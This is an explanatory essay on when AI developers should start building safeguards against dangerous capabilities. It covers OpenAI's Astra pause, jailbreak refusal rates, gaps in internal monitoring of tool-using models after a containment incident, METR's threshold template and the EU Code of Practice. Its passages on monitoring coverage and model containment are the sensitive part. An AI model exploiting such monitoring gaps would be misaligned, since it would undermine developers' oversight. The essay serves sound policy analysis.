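The confirmation relied partly on experts' work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

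The August finding gave OpenAI no lead time to build safeguards. The first model for which it couldn't rule out Critical capability turned out to be Critical. Such a model needs safeguards while it is still in development, so OpenAI had to stop work to make time to build them.

OpenAI had about six months' warning, counting from the first model it treated as High, and used that time well to prepare for misuse by customers. It strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This preparation is probably a large part of why OpenAI could start the rollout within four weeks.

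OpenAI was much less prepared to contain models inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring had not covered all training runs and tests in which models used tools. Staff defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident and were still moving work to the new systems on 18 August. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident, so part of the problem was that it hadn't applied them to its own research.

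Because of the incident, OpenAI had begun securing its research systems before the Astra results came in. Without the break-in, the August pause would probably have lasted longer, but a company can't rely on an accident for early warning.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards took about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

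OpenAI has continued to hold models back. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was withheld because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews make a warning harder to overlook, though they don't provide one any earlier.

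### Above the highest level

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so no further threshold marks increases in danger beyond it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in a test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Both models are classified as Critical. OpenAI used its own judgement in tightening restrictions for the newer model, since no higher level required it to.

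OpenAI has since proposed new thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

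Anthropic's 2023 policy used a closely related measure to track effective compute. Such a measure changes smoothly as models grow, which makes it easier to place a threshold a known distance ahead. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger, so someone would still have to work out what perplexity corresponds to a model that can, for example, attack a power grid. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

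### Thresholds for companies behind the frontier

METR's template is for companies whose models lag behind the best, and it uses two sets of low thresholds. The first covers general abilities such as mathematics and programming, and is set below the level of the best models of early 2024. The second covers tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and is set well below the scores of human experts. METR leaves the exact numbers to each company.

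Once a model reaches any one of these scores, the company must test it for dangerous abilities, and test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute or at least every six months. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it must stop developing frontier models until it can.

The template also deals with jumps between models in a way that a fixed buffer can't. Before a company trains its leading model further, it must write a safety case showing that the next step won't take the model past a danger level without the necessary safeguards, and an outside organisation must approve the case. The company can take a smaller step when its forecasts are uncertain, as they have been in 2026.

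Microsoft's leading-indicator tests resemble METR's general threshold. The company first uses benchmarks of broad abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, to decide which models need closer testing for dangerous abilities. This saves expensive tests for the models most likely to need them. To cover some of the dangers that general benchmarks miss, METR's template applies the stricter measures to any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, whatever its scores.

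Low thresholds suit a company that is catching up, because it can see from the leaders' models roughly what its own will soon be able to do. They don't help the leaders, whose models passed them long ago.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on companies that offer general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most advanced models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

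The Act's obligations are binding, but the Code is voluntary. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model covered by the extra obligations. OpenAI has to meet those obligations whether or not it follows the Code. ALLAI calls the Code the default and most straightforward way to show compliance, and a company that rejects it needs another way.

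According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer following the chapter runs lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment just before release. It compares each risk with tiers it defined in advance, and quantifies a safety margin to allow for gaps in its tests and for safeguards that may work less well than expected.

Unlike Google DeepMind's buffer, this margin helps a developer decide whether a model's current risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place. Allowing for faulty safeguards is a useful addition, because the buffer formula assumes safeguards work once they are finished.

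The Code comes closer to an early alert in its provision that developers estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. A developer could compare this date with the time it needs to build safeguards to decide when to start. If it expects to reach the next tier in eight months and its safeguards take six, it can wait two months. But a forecast alone doesn't produce safeguards, and it can overestimate the time left, as AISI's did in 2026.

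The full assessment, like Google DeepMind's, comes too late to prompt better security. The lighter tests during training can help if the developer has to act on a worrying result.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example framework, based mainly on the chapter, that companies can adapt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might indicate the standards that other countries will come to expect. For now, each developer that follows the chapter chooses its own tiers and works out its own margin, so two companies could both comply but have very different lead times.

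### Which rule protects better

The hypothetical developer from earlier has a danger level of 80, needs four months of engineering time and has a model that scores 46 on 1 January. In this example, the developer can't rule out the danger once a model scores 70.

| Rule | Work starts | Safeguards ready | Pause in training | Time past the danger level without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at 60, but staff may wait until a test shows 80 | 1 October | 1 February | None | 27 weeks |
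| Alert at 60, and staff must start work | 1 April | 1 August | None | 1 week |
| Pause and start work when nobody can rule out 80 | 1 July | 1 November | 4 months | None |
| Start work at 60, and pause when nobody can rule out 80 | 1 April | 1 August | 1 month | None |

An alert that nobody has to act on can be useless, even if it goes off six months before the work begins. The "cannot rule out" rule starts the work three months later than a binding alert, but its pause keeps the model from becoming dangerous in the meantime. Combining the rule with a binding alert shortens the pause from four months to one.

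An early start helps even more when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the model tested in July scores 85 instead of 76. The developer can pause, but it already has a dangerous model whose weights someone might steal. It needs one more month to protect them if it started work in April, but four if it starts in July. OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra in August, although its earlier work on cyber safeguards and the Hugging Face incident had given it a head start.

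The two rules also fail differently under commercial pressure. Ignoring an alert costs a company nothing at first, because the model isn't dangerous yet and customers don't notice, so the company has a motive to postpone the work. A dated work plan, with someone outside the safety team checking progress, would address this. When a model comes close to the danger level, a company that admits it can't rule out the danger may immediately have to delay a release or stop training. That gives it a motive to sound more certain than it is, which METR's requirement for outside approval addresses.

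Competition makes both problems worse. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of having to bear the burden of its pause without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unconditional pledge. An early alert is an easier commitment to keep when companies are competing, because a company can build safeguards while it continues training and needs to stop only if the safeguards aren't ready in time.
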